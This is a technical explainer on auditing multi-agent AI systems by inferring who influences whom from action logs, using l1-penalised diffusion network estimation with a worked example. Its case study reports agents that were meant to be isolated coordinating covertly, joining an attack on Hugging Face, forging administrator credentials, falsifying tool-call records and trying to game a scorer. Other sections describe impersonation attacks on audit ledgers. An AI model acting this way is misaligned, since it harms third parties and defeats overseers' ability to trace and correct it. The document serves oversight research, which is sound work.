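# Inferring which AI agents influence which from their action logs: what l1-regularised structure learning can and cannot support in an audit

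## AI agents, influence between them, and the auditor's question

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that chooses its own steps towards a goal. It runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 such systems, characterises agents by four properties: they operate with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals through planning, act on the world through tools and programming interfaces, and handle underspecified instructions. A multi-agent system is several agents working together. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a research product in which one agent plans the inquiry and then creates others to search for information in parallel.

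According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's June 2026 announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, most multi-agent systems today are teams with a single operator, but agents belonging to different operators are beginning to interact on shared infrastructure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on work in shared codebases and markets, and suggests that they could eventually interact with one another more often than with people.

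The person accountable for what happens in such an environment often has only an action log, a time-stamped record of which agent did what, with or without the text of the messages. Inferring influence from action logs means trying to work out from that record whose actions shaped whose. The purpose may be mundane, such as finding which of forty agents introduced the mistake that made a software release fail. Agents may also be coordinating without permission. The AI evaluation group METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated were exchanging messages on a board of their own. Once an overseer knows that a group is acting together, they need to find out whether one agent is directing the rest.

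Funders want tools for this. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, set aside up to $10 million with its partners. Its *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists the monitoring work the foundation would fund, including algorithms that detect "undesirable or unanticipated coordination between agents", such as coordination through signals hidden in innocent-looking text. The algorithms should work from partial observations of what agents do and send each other, and should preserve privacy if possible. A separate item covers tools that trace a failure back to particular agents, interactions or chains of delegation. A log of names and times without message contents is about as partial as a trace can get while still being useful, and a company might agree to hand it over, so it is worth finding out how much a statistician can learn from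 it.

### Three graphs over the same agents

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Here the points are agents, and the lines are arrows because influence has a direction. An arrow from A to B means that A influences B, and A is called a parent of B. The number of parents B has is its in-degree, written d. An agent influenced by three others has in-degree 3, however many agents it influences itself.

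The same agents can appear in several graphs with different meanings. The permission graph has an arrow wherever one agent is allowed to send messages to another, and an operator can usually read it off a configuration file. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which concerns malicious content spreading through agent teams, uses a graph of this type. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting attacks that spread from agent to agent, starts from a wider "structural possibility graph", which has an arrow wherever one agent could affect another through messages, shared memory, tool outputs or program execution. Two agents that can both write to the same cache have a channel between them, even if nobody intended one.

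The exposure graph has an arrow from A to B if B has received A's output, and the influence graph has one only if that output affected B. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their theory on this distinction in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*. Older models of opinion in social networks assume that people take in everything their neighbours tell them, so exposure and influence coincide. Liu and colleagues argue that the two graphs differ for language models, because a model has a limited context and attends to it selectively.

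They give a formula for the gap. For each reader i and source j they compute a score, which is the weight of i's exposure to j multiplied by j's standing in the whole exposure graph. The influence of j on i is then

C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / Σ_k s_ik^(1/β),

where s is the score and β, the attention width, sets how evenly a reader spreads its attention. Take a reader whose three sources score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1 they get 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the influence. At β = 0.3 the top source takes about 81 per cent and the last about 4. At β = 3 the split is close to even, at 39, 33 and 29. The exposure graph has not changed at all.

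In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, 24 agents each held a different clue to a puzzle, and the best-connected agent was confidently wrong. Moving from narrow to wide attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. However, the influence graph is an input to this experiment, because they calculate the "realised influence" of each arrow from the formula and use it to choose which peers' messages each agent sees. Their most direct evidence that one agent was swaying the others is a control run in which removing the confidently wrong source made the collapse disappear.

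On their account, every influence arrow is also an exposure arrow, which seems right as long as exposure includes files, shared memory and changes to the common environment as well as messages. But exposure doesn't imply permission, since an agent may read things its operator never meant it to see. An auditor looking for unsanctioned coordination would hope to find influence arrows between agents that have no permitted route between them.

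### Changing B and forecasting B

Agent A influences agent B if changing what A does would change what B is likely to do. More exactly, there must be two courses of action for A such that making A follow one rather than the other, with everything else left alone, would change the probabilities of B's actions. An experimenter can test this definition directly by intervening on A. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a clean test of this kind, with agents built on models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing word by word. The experimenters made 1,000 pairs of cases. Within each pair, the receiving agent's own context stayed the same, while one fact on the sender's side changed, and the correct answer changed with it. If the receiver's answer also changes, the difference can only have come from the sender.

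This kind of influence is a tendency, whereas whether A's message at 14:02 led B to delete a file at 14:03 is a question about one occasion. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a paper on rewarding agents for affecting each other, similarly distinguishes the expected effect of an intervention in general from a counterfactual about a specific situation. A graph estimated from hundreds of episodes (an episode is one run of related activity with its own starting event and clock) provides evidence about the tendency. An incident report usually also needs to explain what happened on the single occasion.

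Changing one thing at a time can also miss influence, because when either of two messages is enough to prompt an action, each looks dispensable while the other is there. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, removed messages from conversations that had led an agent to break a rule, then ran the agent again. Where two messages were each enough to support the violation, deleting the single most important one reduced the violation rate only from 99 to 81 per cent. Deleting the group of messages that the paper's method selected reduced it to 7 per cent. Two agents that habitually send B the same advice would each look harmless in such a test. The difficulty eases over many episodes, because in some of them one of the two will happen to be silent.

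The standard notion of influence in forecasting is Granger causality, named after the economist who formalised it. A Granger-causes B if adding A's past to the recorded past of everything else improves the prediction of B. Elvira (2026), in the tutorial *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, stresses that this is a relation between measured signals and implies nothing directly about interventions. His running example is a simplified model of the body in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, and neither of those drives the other. If breathing is not measured, past heart rate helps to forecast blood pressure because it reflects recent breathing, which also affects upcoming blood pressure. A Granger link may therefore appear, even though intervening on heart rate would not change blood pressure. The same problem arises among agents if a scheduler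 missing from the log wakes A at irregular times and B two minutes later. A's activity is then an excellent predictor of B's, but switching A off would not affect B.

The literature on agents uses "influence" for both notions and for others. Venkatesh and colleagues define "causal influence" as predictive information about the target beyond what the target's own history supplies, which is a forecasting notion. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a language model to read the log of a failed task and draw an arrow where one step inherits something from another. Such an arrow reflects an interpretation of the log's content. Any of these kinds of influence may be useful for raising an alarm or deciding where to look first. But someone who shuts down A to protect B because of an arrow between them is relying on the interventional meaning, regardless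 of what the tool computed.

### Four statements an auditor might want to make

An auditor with a log and an estimated graph will want to write down one or more of these:

1. A influences B.
2. A does not influence B.
3. A is the coordinator.
4. Nobody outside the approved channels is coordinating.

Finding one change to A that alters B is enough to show that A influences B. The effect may pass through another agent. If A sways C and C sways B, then A influences B even though the influence graph has no arrow from A to B, because its arrows show only direct influence. Whether an influence counts as direct also depends on which agents are in the log. Elvira works through a chain of this kind and finds that when the middle agent goes unrecorded, the analysis reports the real but indirect effect between its neighbours as a direct link. An auditor can still correctly write "A influences B" in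 that case, but "A instructed B" may be wrong.

The claim that A does not influence B is harder to support, because it covers everything A might do. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (2012) shows that if A's present state adds nothing to the forecast of B's next state, then intervening on A has no effect on B at that next step, provided the set of recorded processes is rich enough. The result depends heavily on that condition. In practice, an estimate of zero can also mean that A and B hardly ever took part in the same episode.

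"Coordinator" could refer to several different quantities in a graph. Venkatesh and colleagues distinguish the origin, where abnormal influence enters, from the amplifier, which reinforces it most, and the bridge, which passes it between parts of the network. An agent could be the origin of most episodes just because the scheduler wakes it first. In interventional terms, the closest meaning of "A is the coordinator" is that changing what A does would change what many of the other agents do. An agent's position in the permission graph is a poor guide to whether it has this kind of influence. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), a study of how influence emerges when agents deliberate, links influence to an agent's confidence, its communication behaviour and how far its opinions align with the others', none of which are listed in a configuration file.

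The all-clear in the last statement is the strongest of the four claims. It covers every channel, including those nobody has thought of, and every ordered pair of agents, of which there are 1,438,800 among 1,200 agents. One missed arrow can make it false. A method can also report a false arrow, which leads to a wrong accusation. An auditor needs to know how often the method makes each error, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

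### A method from the study of news and disease

The statistical method that looks best suited to bare logs predates language model agents. *Estimating Diffusion Network Structures* (Daneshmand, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2014) addresses cases where we can see when events happened but not how they spread. For example, a blog publishes a story without citing where it found it, or an epidemiologist knows when a patient fell ill but usually cannot tell who infected them. The data are a collection of cascades, which in agent logs are episodes. Each is a list of times, with the clock starting at zero. For four agents, one episode might read 0, 4, 9, ∞, meaning that the first agent acted at the start, the second after 4 minutes, the third after 9, and the fourth not at all during the observation period. The task is to infer from many such lists which agents influence which.

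The likelihood of a candidate graph, with a strength attached to each arrow, is the probability it assigns to the observed log. Suppose B acted within a minute of A in eight episodes out of ten. If an arrow from A to B makes that happen 80 per cent of the time, this sequence of hits and misses has probability 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0067. If there is no arrow and B acts in any given minute 10 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.1^8 × 0.9^2, roughly 800,000 times smaller. Fitting by maximum likelihood means searching for the graph and strengths that make the log most probable.

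Adding an arrow never lowers the best achievable likelihood, because the fit can always set the arrow's strength to zero, and a useless arrow will often raise the likelihood slightly by luck. Without a penalty, the search therefore keeps many arrows that reflect coincidence. The remedy relies on sparsity, the expectation that most possible arrows are absent. If each of 1,200 agents has at most five parents, there are at most 6,000 true arrows among the 1.4 million candidates. A penalised fit keeps an arrow only if it improves the likelihood by more than the penalty for including it. The l1 penalty is proportional to the summed sizes of the estimated influences, which pushes the weak ones to exactly zero.

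This arithmetic cannot distinguish influence from forecasting. The unlogged scheduler, waking A and then B a little later, could produce the same eight hits out of ten and the same large ratio in favour of an arrow. The arrows in the model of Daneshmand and colleagues have a causal meaning because the model assumes that, after the first infection in a cascade, every later one comes from somebody in the network who already had it. That is a fair description of measles on a closed ward, but anyone who applies the model to agents has to justify the assumption.

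## What agents' logs record and what they miss

The method of Daneshmand and colleagues needs only three facts about each action: which agent took it, when, and in which episode. Agent logs usually hold far more, but these three facts are also the most likely to be missing or wrong once agents leave the routes their operator planned for them.

### The fields of a log entry

In most agent software, small pieces of code write a log entry each time an agent calls its language model or a tool. For one step of a software release, the entry might contain the following:

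| Field | Example | Use in an analysis of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | reviewer-2 | a point in the graph |
| Time | 14:03:07 | order and delay |
| Tool call | read a file | deciding which events count as acting |
| Arguments | plan.md | what the agent read or changed |
| Output | the file's 212 lines | what the agent was exposed to |
| Parent task | "check release", opened by planner | who delegated the work, and a candidate for the episode |

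*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies of agents' logs. It sorts the logs' contents into the agents' identities and relations, the inputs and results of each operation, running data such as times and costs, the reasoning an agent wrote out, and the permissions it acted under. Logging systems commonly keep the first three. Fewer keep reasoning or permissions, so an auditor looking for unsanctioned contact may have to get the permission graph elsewhere.

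Most of the systems in the survey record from inside the agent's software. A few record from outside, for instance at the gateway between agents and external tools. These can capture activity that internal logging misses, but someone then has to work out which agent was responsible. Wang and colleagues find that few systems combine the two approaches.

An auditor can use the parent-task field to divide a log into episodes, since tracing software typically gives all the entries from one job a common identifier. These episodes follow the operator's plan of the work, so if two agents on separate jobs influence each other, their actions fall into different episodes. The method only compares times within an episode, so it cannot find the arrow between those agents, however much data there is. An auditor who suspects contact across jobs has to define episodes another way, perhaps by starting one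 whenever a particular file or topic first appears.

### Which arrows the log already contains

A provenance record is a log entry showing which message or file an agent read before it acted. Where such records exist, an analyst can draw some arrows without statistics, but these arrows don't all mean the same thing.

Delegation entries are the strongest evidence of influence in the logs. If planner had not opened the task, reviewer-2 would not have started work on it, so the delegation arrow is very nearly an influence arrow by construction. An entry showing that reviewer-2 read planner's file establishes only that reviewer-2 was exposed to it. Determining whether the file changed what reviewer-2 did still requires inference or an experiment.

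Other exposure arrows are missing from the tree of tasks. Suppose a planner calls a coder and then a tester, and the tester reads a file that the coder wrote. The tree shows both as children of the planner, with no line between them. An analyst can recover the link by matching the log entry for the write with the entry for the read. If the software logs writes but not reads, the analyst has only timing as evidence. Wang and colleagues find this sort of gap across the field, with logs that describe each agent's local actions in detail but inconsistently keep the information connecting one agent's activity to another's.

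Among the tools in the survey that build graphs from logs, PROV-AGENT assembles a lineage from recorded relations, and Graph of Trace uses dependencies that the agents themselves report. BPOP instead infers which steps must come before which others from how their order varies over repeated runs. The l1-penalised method also infers its graph, but it can use provenance, mainly to rule arrows out. If the log captures everything B read, by every route, and none of it came from A, then A has no direct influence on B and the fit can leave out the arrow from A to B. This could rule out many arrows, but only if the record of reads is complete.

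*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent teams, indicates how much it helps an auditor to know which agents received and used which outputs. The task was to identify the agents responsible for an attack, either from the native records that the communication protocols produce on their own or from a log that also included these links. The average F1 over fifteen cases, which falls when the auditor misses a culprit or accuses an innocent agent, was 29.7 per cent with the native records and 95.5 per cent with the links. In five of the cases, F1 was zero with the native records.

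The benchmark's richer log was designed for this purpose, so 95.5 per cent is probably close to the best one could hope for. The low figure seems more useful to an auditor, who will usually inherit whatever log the operator kept. Recording more about each agent separately would not necessarily have raised the low figure.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace how they functioned, as Alzahrani and Alaskar note in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026). Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, such as screening job applicants, regardless of whether it consists of agents. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

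These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation delayed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Even then, the logging article mostly describes what the logs are for rather than specifying their fields, so an operator may well be able to comply without recording which agent read what.

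### The OpenAI message board as a test of logs

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each with its own task. None had a permitted route to any other, so the permission graph had no arrows. But about 1,200 of the agents used a message board of their own, which ran on a shared internal service. By the end of 13 July these agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that messages from peers "started to influence each other's behavior and reasoning".

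Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what had happened. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. The board showed what agents had posted, under names they had chosen themselves, but the investigators needed the transcripts to learn who had read a post.

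The investigators reconstructed which agents affected which by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check this, they drew 100 messages at random and had an AI model search the transcripts for the origin of each. The model found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For six more, it found what the investigators believe was the right agent, but not the action.

A model went through every transcript, picked out the most important posts each agent wrote and read, and matched the two. It also rated, from 1 to 5, how much the agent changed what it was doing after each read. This comes closer to influence than a record of exposure, because it considers the reader's response. But the ratings are still a model's interpretation of transcripts, and nobody reran an agent without the message. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model the investigators used, was also the model behind about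 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberately misleading analysis.

The matching did identify coordinators. One agent sent roughly 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment traceable to this coordinator, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. This share includes indirect links, so it measures the coordinator's reach rather than how many agents have an arrow directly from it. Some of the nine might also have done the same work unasked. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about how their tasks were scored, but only 25 as responding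 to an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check these labels closely.

A smaller case from the board shows that a log of names and times can miss whether an agent copied an idea or had it independently. On the evening of 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, and announced this on the board. About five hours later another agent created one. It reasoned that it was introducing a new convention because the board had become cluttered, and the investigators believe it had the idea independently. Some eight hours after that a further mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes yet another agent had set up its own, after inspecting the earlier mailbox and reasoning explicitly about using the same convention. From the times alone, this would look like a single idea spreading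 from agent to agent.

So there was influence in one case and probably none in the other, and the evidence for this is in the reasoning. A statistical method might distinguish the two cases by their typical delay, but only if the same agents went through similar sequences many times, and new conventions don't arise often enough for that.

### Times good to a minute, mostly

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten errors were under about a minute, and 99.8 per cent were under five minutes.

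That is impressive for a reconstruction and good enough to follow a campaign that lasted days, but it is less suitable for a method that depends on the order of events. An arrow from A to B can explain B's action only if A acted first, so swapping their times turns evidence that A influenced B into evidence that B influenced A. Suppose the errors were independent and followed a bell curve with a median size of 12 seconds. Two actions 20 seconds apart would appear in the wrong order about one time in five, and two actions a minute apart about one time in a hundred. The real errors have a longer tail than a bell curve, so the second figure is too low. On a board where a new message or file arrived every six or seven seconds on average, many candidate causes are too close in time to an action for the log to show reliably which came first.

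The test also favoured easy cases, because known times cluster and a hidden time in a cluster can be estimated from others close to it. METR warns that estimates may be wrong by hours where known times were sparse, or near the beginning or end of a transcript. The largest error in the test was about nine hours. A few errors that large could lead a model to infer influence that looks convincing but runs in the wrong direction, so an auditor should give each action a range of possible times or drop the stretches with few known times.

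### Who is missing from the list

The investigators' first set of transcripts covered about 285 agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later checked about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and found that only 25 per cent came from agents in this set. A graph fitted to those 285 agents would have omitted the agents that wrote most of these messages, and two agents influenced by the same omitted agent could have appeared to influence each other.

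OpenAI then supplied a larger set, found by searching for references to the board. METR estimates that the agents in the combined data produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts have gaps or end early, the data capture a little over 90 per cent of what agents did there. Some communication took place elsewhere, including outside the shared service. The investigators believe this was a small minority, but a search for references to the board would have missed any agent that used only another channel. They could estimate how complete their data were by checking two independent records, the posts and the transcripts, against each other, which an auditor with a single action log cannot do.

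Missing endings cause less obvious errors. If an agent never acts in an episode, its inaction counts as evidence against the arrows pointing to it, because its supposed parents acted and it did not respond. That inference fails if the agent acted after its transcript broke off. One message in the sample of 100 appeared about three and a half hours after the corresponding transcript ended. Many agents also stopped at once around 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Their silence afterwards is not evidence about who influenced them. The fit therefore requires the time when observation of each agent ended, which may differ from the time the log as a whole stops.

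Agents had also falsified tool-call records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the alterations the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR notes that subtler ones could have gone undetected. A method that uses only agents' names and the times of their actions can tolerate an entry that misdescribes a command, provided the name and time are right. But if the analyst first selects certain actions, such as every attempt to open a particular file, a false description can add or remove an event. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer of their test, not human investigators. Agents trying to fool investigators might have concentrated on the entries an auditor would look for.

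By the end, the data might have supported an analysis of effects that take many minutes or hours. Getting the data to that state took three visits, repeated disclosures by OpenAI, and a good share of the investigation's roughly $400,000 in model usage. By then the investigators could read the messages and the agents' reasoning, so they had much less need to infer influence from timing.

### When the ledger names the wrong agent

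On the OpenAI board, anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but there were only 429 signed messages by the end of that day. The investigators could rely on the names because they could check them against transcripts.

Alzahrani and Alaskar tested what happens when an auditor has only the central record. Their clinical research pipeline had two agents, a worker and a reviewer, on separate networks. Every message between them passed through a relay, which checked it against a list of permitted routes and wrote an entry in an audit ledger. The system had passed its own verification tests. A scripted attacker then acted as a compromised worker and tried twelve kinds of attack, 100 times each.

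The relay stopped all 500 attempts to bypass it or use a forbidden route, but all 600 attempts at six other kinds of attack succeeded. In one kind, 100 messages impersonated the reviewer, and the ledger recorded them all under the reviewer's name. Another was reading a different component's messages, which left no entry. In a third, the worker marked another component's messages as handled, and the ledger recorded an ordinary acknowledgement without identifying who made it.

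Impersonation makes an arrow in the graph start at the wrong agent, while a secret read hides a real exposure. A false acknowledgement makes it look as if a component handled a message it may never have seen. More data would not correct these errors, because they are systematic. If the worker always poses as the reviewer, every additional episode adds evidence for a false arrow from the reviewer, and the l1 penalty will not remove it.

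Alzahrani and Alaskar then gave each agent its own secret credential and had the relay identify the sender from the credential instead of the message. They also blocked replayed requests, restricted each mailbox to its owner, closed the ledger to agents and removed the route to the internet. The original version had stopped 500 of the 1,200 attempts, and the new one stopped them all. It also logged each refused relay request under the credential used to make it. The median delay added by the relay for a small message rose from 0.29 to 0.53 milliseconds. Since the added delay is so small, there seems to be little reason to run a multi-agent system without authenticated names.

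The experiment used no language model and assumed that the relay and its host were trustworthy. Credentials cannot protect a ledger if agents can take over the machine that keeps it. According to OpenAI, its agents had forged administrator credentials for the shared service by 13 July, so the equivalent assumption did not hold there. The investigators' copy of the board dates from 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board by then, but cannot rule it out.

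Even when a log correctly names the sender of every message, it does not always show which agent was responsible for a malicious action. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents pass parts of a task down a chain and sign what they send, and an auditor examines the signed trace for the source of a malicious action. The auditor returns a "blame set" of every agent whose guilt would fit the violation. If the culprit is in a set of four, the auditor has perfect recall but a precision of one in four. Comparing the same agents over many episodes might narrow the set, if the other agents reliably change their behaviour after one of its members acts.

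## Turning a log into a likelihood and fitting a sparse graph

A raw log is one long stream of entries, but an auditor needs separate episodes to compare the same agents across them. Someone has to decide what counts as an event, where each episode begins and ends, and which agents could have influenced which. These decisions can change the resulting graph as much as any statistical setting.

### Events, episodes and candidates

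Process mining reconstructs working procedures from their logs. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) describes the field's standard log format, in which each event has a case identifier, an activity and a time, and events with the same identifier form a trace. In an influence audit, each episode is a case. The activity is harder to fill in, because two agents doing the same thing rarely describe it in the same words. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads all the recorded conversations, writes a shared list of activity labels and gives every turn a label from the list. An auditor who has the message contents could do the same, but if the log has only names and times, the auditor has to accept whatever the logging software marked as an action.

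Wang and colleagues separate logging of whole runs, of individual calls to models and tools, and of communication between agents. If every tool call counts as an event, a busy agent may produce hundreds of events an hour, mostly because it is continuing its own work. Counting only messages would miss an agent that copies a file without sending one. A narrower event is usually better, such as the first time each agent opens a certain file or uses a new convention. An arrow in the fitted graph then represents influence on that behaviour only. For example, agent A might affect whether agent B opens a credentials file without affecting when B posts messages.

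Dividing the log into episodes often takes more information than fitting the model. Gomez-Rodriguez, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2011), in *Uncovering the Temporal Dynamics of Diffusion Networks*, introduced the model that Daneshmand and colleagues later analysed, and tried it on news sites and blogs. They defined a cascade as a set of time-stamped hyperlinks between sites referring to the same or closely related information, which gave them 116,234 cascades among 500 sites. The fit used only the times, but they needed the links, a kind of provenance record, to know which times belonged together. Without links or contents, an auditor might start a new episode after every long silence, but that rule would be useless on a message board as busy as the one the OpenAI agents used.

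A log of discussion threads is already divided by thread. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) studied the first week of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents can post, and measured time in each thread from its opening post. Most of the archive's approximately 223,000 comments respond directly to the opening post, and most never received a reply. Threads like these provide plenty of evidence about who responds to the opening agent, but little about influence among the commenters.

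The last decision is which agents to include as candidate parents of the agent under study. Leaving out a real parent does more damage than including an irrelevant agent, because the fit will attribute the missing parent's effect to another candidate. A scheduler or a human operator can also be a candidate if the log records when they acted.

### How an episode unfolds in the model

In the model, one source agent acts at time zero. A random delay then starts on each arrow leading out of it. If the agent at the far end has not yet acted when a delay runs out, it acts, and delays start on its own outgoing arrows. A delay can easily outlast the observation period, in which case the log shows an agent that did nothing. An agent with several parents acts when the first of their delays runs out, and the model treats the parent with that delay as the only cause of the action in that episode.

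Each arrow has a transmission rate α, which sets how short its delays tend to be. Three functions describe a delay of length τ. The density f(τ) gives the relative likelihood of each length. The survival function S(τ) is the probability that the delay lasts longer than τ. The hazard H(τ) = f(τ)/S(τ) is the rate at which the delay is ending at τ, given that it has lasted until then. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues consider three families:

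| Family | Survival S(τ) | Hazard H(τ) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−ατ) | α | a reaction is equally likely at every moment |
| Power law | (τ/δ)^(−α), for τ above a minimum δ | α/τ | mostly early reactions, with some very late ones |
| Rayleigh | e^(−ατ²/2) | ατ | a slow start, a peak, then a rapid end |

With exponential delays and a rate of 0.25 per minute, the average delay is four minutes, and 37 per cent of delays are longer than that. The exponential family is the easiest to calculate with but isn't always plausible. On Moltbook, the few replies that came usually arrived within seconds. A single exponential rate cannot reproduce this, because a rate low enough to make replies so rare would also make them slow.

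### The likelihood of one episode

Suppose A and B both act, and later D acts. Either A's delay ran out at that moment while B's was still going, or the reverse. The likelihood of D's action at that time is therefore

f_A × S_B + f_B × S_A = S_A × S_B × (H_A + H_B),

where each function takes the time since that agent acted. The same pattern holds for any number of earlier agents: multiply all the survival functions, then multiply by the sum of the hazards. If D has still not acted when observation ends at time T, every delay leading to D must have outlasted the period, so D's factor is just the product of the survival functions up to T. The likelihood of the episode is the product of these factors over all the agents except the source, whose action the model takes as given. The likelihood of the whole log is the product over episodes.

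It is easier to work with logarithms. Gomez-Rodriguez, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating Diffusion Networks*, the journal version of the 2014 paper, write out D's contribution for exponential delays. If D acts at time t_D, it is

log(Σ α_j) − Σ α_j (t_D − t_j),

and if D stays silent it is

−Σ α_j (T − t_j),

where each sum runs over the candidates j that acted before D did, or before observation ended. The logarithm is larger when the candidates that have already acted have high rates at the moment D acts. The remaining terms count against a candidate for every minute that passes between its action and D's. Evidence against an arrow is thus time spent without a response, and a candidate with a high rate loses more for each such minute.

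### One fit per agent, and the penalty

The rates of the arrows into D appear only in D's factor. The full log-likelihood is therefore a sum of terms, one for each agent, that an analyst can maximise separately. For 1,200 agents this means 1,200 fits with 1,199 rates each, but an auditor who only wants to know who influences one agent needs just one fit. The fits can also run in parallel. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues estimated in 2011 that 25 processors could handle a network of 16,000 nodes in under four hours. Each fit is convex for all three delay families, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

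Daneshmand and colleagues choose the rates into D that minimise

−(1/n) × (sum of D's contributions over the n episodes) + λ × Σ α_j,

with every rate at least zero. The second term is the l1 penalty, and λ sets its size. The restriction to non-negative rates makes the sum of absolute sizes a plain sum, and it also means that an agent can prompt another but never restrain it.

With exponential delays, the log-likelihood already falls by α_j for every minute D goes without responding to candidate j. A penalty of λ has exactly the same effect as adding λ minutes without a response for each candidate in every episode, including episodes where the candidate did not act.

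Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues argued in 2011 that waiting already works as a penalty, so a second one is unnecessary, and they presented the absence of a tuning parameter as an advantage. The 2014 paper added the l1 term to prove that a finite number of episodes is enough for exact recovery, under the incoherence condition and other conditions. In the proof, λ shrinks in proportion to √(log p / n), where p is roughly the number of candidates. The proof also involves a constant that depends on the unknown true graph, so in practice an auditor has to try a range of penalties and see which arrows remain.

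### The soft-thresholding algorithm

The algorithm starts with a positive rate for every candidate and repeats one update:

new α_j = the larger of 0 and [α_j − L × gradient_j − L × λ].

The gradient is how much the unpenalised misfit would grow per unit increase in α_j, and L is a small step size. The update moves each rate in the direction that improves the fit, subtracts the penalty, and sets the rate to zero if the result is negative.

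For exponential delays the gradient is

gradient_j = (1/n) × [W_j − Σ 1/h].

Here W_j is the total time D spent without responding after j had acted. The sum covers the episodes in which j acted before D, and h is the combined rate of all the candidates that acted before D in that episode. If j was the only one and its rate is low, 1/h is large and pushes j's rate up strongly. If other candidates with high rates had also acted, 1/h is small and pushes j's rate up only weakly, because those candidates already explain D's action.

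The rates reach exactly zero because, at each step, the penalty subtracts the same amount from a rate however small it has become. A penalty on the squares of the rates would subtract less as a rate shrank, leaving many arrows with tiny rates. Daneshmand and colleagues allow either a fixed step size or a search for a good one. With exponential delays, the step must be small enough that the update does not set the rates of all the candidates for one of D's actions to zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

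### A small log worked by hand

In this example, we want to know which of three candidate agents, A, B and C, influence agent D. The invented log below covers five episodes, each observed for ten minutes. A dash means the agent did not act.

| Episode | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | – | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | – | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | – | – | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | – | – | 0 | – |

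The waiting times after A are 4, 6, 2 and 4 minutes, 16 in total. After B they are 1 and 1, so 2 in total. After C they are 6 minutes in episode 4 and the full 10 in episode 5, again 16. Writing a, b and c for the three rates, and multiplying the misfit by five to clear the fraction, the unpenalised fit minimises

16a + 2b + 16c − 2 log(a + b) − log(a) − log(a + c).

The minimum is at a = 1/7, b = 6/7 and c = 0. C drops out even without a penalty, because A can explain D's action in episode 4 and D did nothing for ten minutes after C acted in episode 5. B has the strongest estimated influence, at six times A's rate, because D twice acted a minute after B. But the evidence for B is thin. With A as the only parent, at a rate of 4/16 = 0.25, the log is still about a fifth as probable as it is with B included.

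Because of the penalty's interpretation as extra waiting, solving the problem for other values of λ only requires adding 5λ to each of the three waiting times:

| λ (minutes) | Rate from A | Rate from B | Rate from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.143 | 0.357 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.129 | 0 | 0 |

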